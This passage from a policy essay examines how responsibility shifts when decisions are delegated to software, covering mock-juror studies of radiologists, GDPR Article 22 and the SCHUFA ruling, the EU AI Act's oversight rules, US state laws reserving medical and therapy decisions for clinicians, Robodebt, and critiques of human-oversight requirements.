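None of these experiments establishes that delegators feel less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) in which people who shared a decision about money with a machine felt about as guilty and responsible as those who shared it with another person. The evidence that delegation changes people's behavior is much stronger than the evidence about why it does.

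### A driver and a car

Blame can shift toward a person who stays on to watch the machine. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. When only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed the human and the machine about equally for it, with average ratings of 53 and 50.

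When the human driver and the automated car both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more, by about 17 points in the first study. They also blamed the car less if a human was supposed to intervene and failed to, giving it an average rating of 60 for hitting a pedestrian, compared with 76 when nobody was responsible for watching it. These ratings combined blame for the car with blame for the company that made it, so a manufacturer could reduce its share of the blame by asking a person to keep watch. The difference disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

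### Radiologists and mock jurors

Radiologists also share their work with software. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists as jurors would. In one invented case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain and the patient sued.

When the description didn't mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist who had missed the bleeding. This fell to 50% if an AI system had missed it too, and rose to nearly 75% if the radiologist had wrongly overruled an AI that found it. Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported that a scan was clear. Only a third of them sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding.

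It may be reasonable to judge a radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct warning, because the warning gave her a reason to look again. But jurors see only the warning that turned out to be right. If most warnings are false, as they were with Epic's sepsis program, a careful doctor has to reject many of them and will eventually reject a correct one.

The same team later tested whether reading the scan twice would protect the radiologist from blame. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who wrongly overruled the AI. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty if she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if she read it both before and after. The second reading reduced the blame but made no difference to the patient, who suffered the same brain damage in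 both versions. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether reading twice would also protect her when the AI misses something.

A doctor can be better off agreeing with an AI system even if her treatment stays the same. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which 2,000 Americans judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice before a patient came to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with Americans and Germans, using a case about a dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

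Americans rated a doctor who chose the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the AI had recommended something else. They rated a doctor who chose a nonstandard dose 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if it had not. For either dose, the rating was about 0.4 points higher when the doctor's choice matched the AI's recommendation.

The study also included 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. Their ratings of the standard dose differed little with the AI's support (6.03) and without it (5.79). But they rated the nonstandard dose about 6.1 with the AI's support and 5.31 without it, a bigger gap than among the Americans. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the German doctors seemed to give the AI's advice comparatively more weight, so being judged by experts may not protect a doctor who disagrees with a machine.

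### Managers and reviewers under different pressures

Suppose a hospital manager sets screening software to reduce the number of scans that need a second reader, and a radiologist signs the reports. The die-roll experiments suggest that a general target makes it easier for the manager to ask for something she would hesitate to spell out, so she is under too little pressure to be careful. The mock-juror studies suggest that the radiologist takes a risk each time she overrules the software, so she is under too much pressure to agree with it. Having her sign the reports may also reduce the blame on the hospital and the software's manufacturer, which is how a moral crumple zone forms.

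The experiments are a problem for the permissive view but don't refute it, because courts don't have to follow ordinary instincts about blame. The students in Zurich knew exactly who had done what and still spared the delegator. English judges, however, apply a rule that solicitors answer for the work they delegate. They made the solicitor Elman pay for litigation he had left to his clerk, and in *Ayinde* they cleared the paralegal and referred her supervisor to his regulator. The experiments are a reason to have such rules and to apply them to whoever set the software's goals as well as to whoever signed its output. They are also a reason to make managers write down their instructions in enough detail that someone can later ask them to justify each one.

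### What claims and disciplinary findings could add

How someone behaves when she can gain 25 cents is a poor guide to how she behaves when her licence or her company's profits are at stake. Larger sums might tempt more people to cheat, or make them more afraid of getting caught. Still, Köbis and colleagues note that cheating in die-roll tasks predicts real misconduct such as fare-dodging, so experiments with small stakes are informative.

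Mock jurors read a short summary and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear experts for both sides and then deliberate together. Even if 53% of individuals would find against a radiologist, it is hard to predict what a jury of twelve would decide. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, as Penn State points out, so jurors' views matter mainly through lawyers' expectations of them.

Claims records would provide better evidence. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of claims against radiologists involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged about $344,000 from 2010 to 2025. If insurers also recorded whether software had flagged the scan and whether the radiologist agreed, researchers could find out whether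 overruling the software leads to more claims or larger payments.

They would also need to count the scans that never led to a claim. Fifty claims after 1,000 rejected warnings would be alarming, but fifty after 100,000 might not be. Claims could become more common even if radiologists were as careful as before, because a stored warning gives the patient's lawyer evidence.

Disciplinary findings are much rarer. *Medical disciplinary jurisprudence in alleged malpractice in radiology* examines Dutch verdicts from 2010 to 2019, and the disciplinary court upheld a complaint, at least in part, in only ten of them. Ten cases are too few to measure a shift in blame. But written findings give reasons, so they could show whether a tribunal asked who had chosen the software and set the radiologist's workload, or looked only at the person who signed.

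To find out whether managers behave worse when they delegate to software, researchers would need to check the work itself, because people don't complain about cheating they haven't noticed. A company could randomly assign some teams to give their software explicit rules and others to give it only a goal, then have outside auditors check a sample of each team's cases for false or misleading statements.

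## Which decisions current rules reserve for a person

An organisation that can choose how much a person has to do may choose whatever best protects it from blame. Some laws limit that choice. The strictest reserve certain acts for a person, such as refusing to pay for an operation. Others require someone to review software's output, or at least to be able to. The weakest require only a person's name on the result, such as the doctor's name in the later stages of Utah's prescription programme.

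### When a score becomes a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. By default, the article therefore reserves these decisions for a human. A company may still automate one if a contract makes it necessary, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the affected person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the affected person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result, so the article reserves only a review in these cases, for people who ask for one.

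A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". To prevent this, 2018 guidance from European regulators requires the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision is harder to classify when the employee has that authority but nearly always follows the software's suggestion.

The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. It was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency estimates how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. When OQ asked about her score, SCHUFA gave it to her and outlined how it calculates scores,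 but kept the details secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might not get a proper explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe one and the lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The ruling did not ban credit scores, but SCHUFA needed one of the Article 22 exceptions to produce such scores lawfully, and the German court was left to determine whether German law validly permits them.

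Advice can turn into a decision without anyone delegating the decision. Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency to advise its staff. Employees have to explain any default on a loan to a low scorer, but they never have to justify refusing such a loan. After a few years, nobody at the bank lends below a certain score, although the bank never gave the agency the power to refuse loans. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank has kept formal authority, but the agency has gained real authority.

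The ruling doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Like how often judges amend drafts, how often employees follow the score is an imperfect test of reliance. A better test would be to give employees the same file with different scores and see whether their answers changed.

A later ruling clarified what people can learn about such decisions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone company refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. In February 2025, the court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the agency had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. According to Mondaq, an agency that objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the material to a regulator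 or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Article 22 may soon allow more automation. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, objected that the European Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states' first draft appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article's structure. But a May draft from the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states negotiate, still seems to let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if an employee could have made it. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the member states agreed on their position in October and that Parliament should agree on its own in February 2027.

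### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the software as well as its use. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
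- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 generally requires that these people be able to review the system's outputs, but not that they check each one. A bank could therefore give an employee every power the article lists and still leave most refusals unreviewed. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

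Article 14's provision on automation bias is also weak, because learning how AI fails did not fully protect the doctors in Pakistan from its bad advice. The article would be more demanding if it required organisations to measure how many of the system's errors their overseers catch.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, public benefits and the other uses listed in the Act's third annex, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. Companies can mostly keep using systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless the design changes significantly.

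### Owing an explanation without having the evidence

An overseer who can reverse a refusal may still be unable to explain it. Piernot and Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that EU law is getting better at identifying who has the legal duty, but that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so.

Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant after software screens her application. One company may supply the software, another the model it relies on, and a third the servers. The employer may have a record of the application and the result, but not of the model's version, its instructions or the threshold she missed. If a supplier has updated the model by the time she complains, it may be impossible to work out why the software screened her out.

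This is the SCHUFA problem with more companies involved. The employer can still answer for its choice of supplier, since it could have insisted on better records before buying the software. The American states that bought welfare software nobody would explain to them could have done the same. However, a small employer can hardly dictate terms to a large technology company, so a rule that binds only the employer will often fail.

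Mike (2026) argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that AI must be explainable to meet the article's transparency requirements. But explainable software would not help the applicant if nobody knew which version had screened her. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed those duties too.

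### Acts that American states reserve for clinicians

Several American states reserve particular acts in healthcare for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using software to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. A physician or another competent licensed clinician must make that decision after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may still collect records and compare a request with guidelines. It can probably approve requests as well, although one sentence of the act assigns every determination of medical necessity to a clinician.

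California already required clinicians to make these denials before it passed the act, but a clinician's approval doesn't show that she read the file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged treatments that did not match the diagnosis. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and denied nobody care, because patients had already received the treatment. California's act should rule out such quick denials where medical necessity is at issue, since nobody can consider a patient's circumstances in a second. But it sets no minimum time and does not require insurers to publish how long their reviewers take, so patients can't easily tell whether it has changed anything.

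Since January 2026, Nebraska has prohibited insurers from using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary. An insurer could perhaps comply by having someone agree with the algorithm. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, is stricter about the review, requiring a medical director to examine each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Both laws allow software to recommend a denial. It is too early to know whether either has reduced wrongful denials.

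Illinois reserves therapy as a whole for licensed professionals, under a law that took effect in August 2025. They may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, detect clients' emotions or make therapeutic decisions on its own. AI may schedule appointments, send bills and help with notes, and it may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. A professional who wants AI to record or transcribe a session needs the client's written consent. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

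The first visible effect was on companies that sell therapy apps. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that one app, Ash, had stopped serving people in Illinois and was urging them to complain to their legislators. The law is harder to apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because their makers don't market them as therapy even though many people use them that way. It may therefore push some people from apps designed for therapy to general chatbots. Nobody yet knows whether the law has left people in Illinois better off.

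Nevada passed similar restrictions in 2025. Utah instead lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that users are talking to AI and protect users' data. Some evidence supports Utah's approach. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot, for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among Therabot users, much more than among those who waited. But it is easy for a treatment to outperform a waiting list, and staff monitored the chatbot's messages for safety, which most commercial apps may not do.

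### Deciding by profession or by task

These laws mostly assign work according to who has traditionally done it. Tomašev and colleagues instead consider the task itself, asking how easy the result is to verify, whether it can be undone, and whether success is a matter of fact or preference. Sending an email requires stricter control than drafting one because it cannot be undone. A subjective task, such as designing an attractive logo, needs a person to say what she wants and respond to successive versions. If a result is too subjective or expensive to verify, the delegator should divide the task into smaller parts until someone can check each one.

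The table applies both approaches to four tasks.

| Task | What the rules reserve | Can someone verify it? | Can someone undo it? | Is success a matter of preference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge letter in Britain | A doctor checks and signs it | Mostly, against the records | Yes, until the hospital sends it | Very little |
| Insurance denial in California | A clinician decides that the care is unnecessary | Partly | The refusal, but not harm from delay | Partly |
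| Benefits decision in the EU | A person decides, unless an exception applies | The sums easily, some facts with difficulty | The payment, but not an eviction | Depends on the benefit |
| Therapy session in Illinois | A licensed professional conducts it | With difficulty | No | To a large extent |

The two approaches give almost the same result for the discharge letter, which a doctor can check and correct before it goes out. But under the task criteria, a second program could compare the drug list with the hospital's prescriptions, perhaps more reliably than a tired doctor. The doctor would then check only what the program could not, such as whether the letter matches what she told the patient.

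The criteria and current rules conflict on some insurance denials. Suppose an insurer covers a back operation only after six weeks of physiotherapy, and the records show that the patient has had none. Anyone can verify this, so the criteria seem to allow software to refuse the request. California still requires a clinician to decide if the refusal is based on medical necessity, and the clinician may notice a reason physiotherapy would be dangerous for this patient.

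This case also exposes a weakness in the criteria, which mainly address whether the delegator, here the insurer, gets the result it asked for. Software could follow the insurer's instructions perfectly and still treat the patient unfairly. Denials are also less reversible in practice than the right to appeal suggests, because few patients use it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal marketplace denied in 2023.

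Dividing the task between software and officials works well for benefits. German administrative law lets an authority fully automate an official decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. The second condition is close to the criterion of subjectivity. For example, software could calculate a pension from a record of contributions, while an official decided whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple.

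However, a calculation that is easy to verify can still be the wrong one to use. Until 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme estimated benefit recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when he received benefits. Averaging would assign him A$1,000 for every fortnight, so he would appear to have concealed income while on benefits. A program could confirm that the division was correct. The scheme demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, often without an official examining their case, and the government later admitted that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful.

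The two approaches differ most on therapy sessions. Therapy scores badly on verification and reversal because it is hard to measure what one conversation achieved or take back a harmful remark, which supports Illinois's ban. But if success depends partly on the client's preferences, the client is well placed to say whether a conversation helped, and the law does not let her choose a machine therapist even if she knows the risks. The criteria would also allow a therapist to delegate parts of the work, such as guiding a client through a breathing exercise between sessions. Illinois prohibits AI from doing this if it counts as therapeutic communication. Legislators may reasonably worry that someone in a crisis cannot judge the risks well, but that better justifies restricting AI for people in crisis than for everyone.

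### When a required human protects a bad system

Most of these laws are based on the assumption that involving a person makes a decision safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule the software, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they rely too much on the software's bad advice and often override its good advice.

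Green thinks such policies can be worse than useless, because they make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency that wants to score benefit claimants for fraud can answer its critics by promising that an official will make every final decision. That promise may help the agency introduce a system the public would otherwise have rejected. If the scores are unfair, the agency and its supplier can then blame the official for not overruling them.

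Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the proposal before anyone approved it. An agency could no longer cite its officials as a safeguard without showing that they catch errors.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Robodebt did harm partly because it removed officials who used to investigate discrepancies. This reply succeeds only if those officials could question the method as well as the result. An official with time to ask for payslips would have discovered that many of the debts were false, but one whose managers told her to apply the averaging formula would have repeated the mistake.

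A better reply is that a human reviewer can do more than check the software's work. Under Article 22, someone who asks for human intervention can also give their side, and they may know facts the software didn't use. The man with the false debt knows which months he worked. An official can listen to him, look at his payslips and cancel the debt without being good at detecting software errors. This works even where unaided review fails, but like a right of appeal, it protects only the people who use it.
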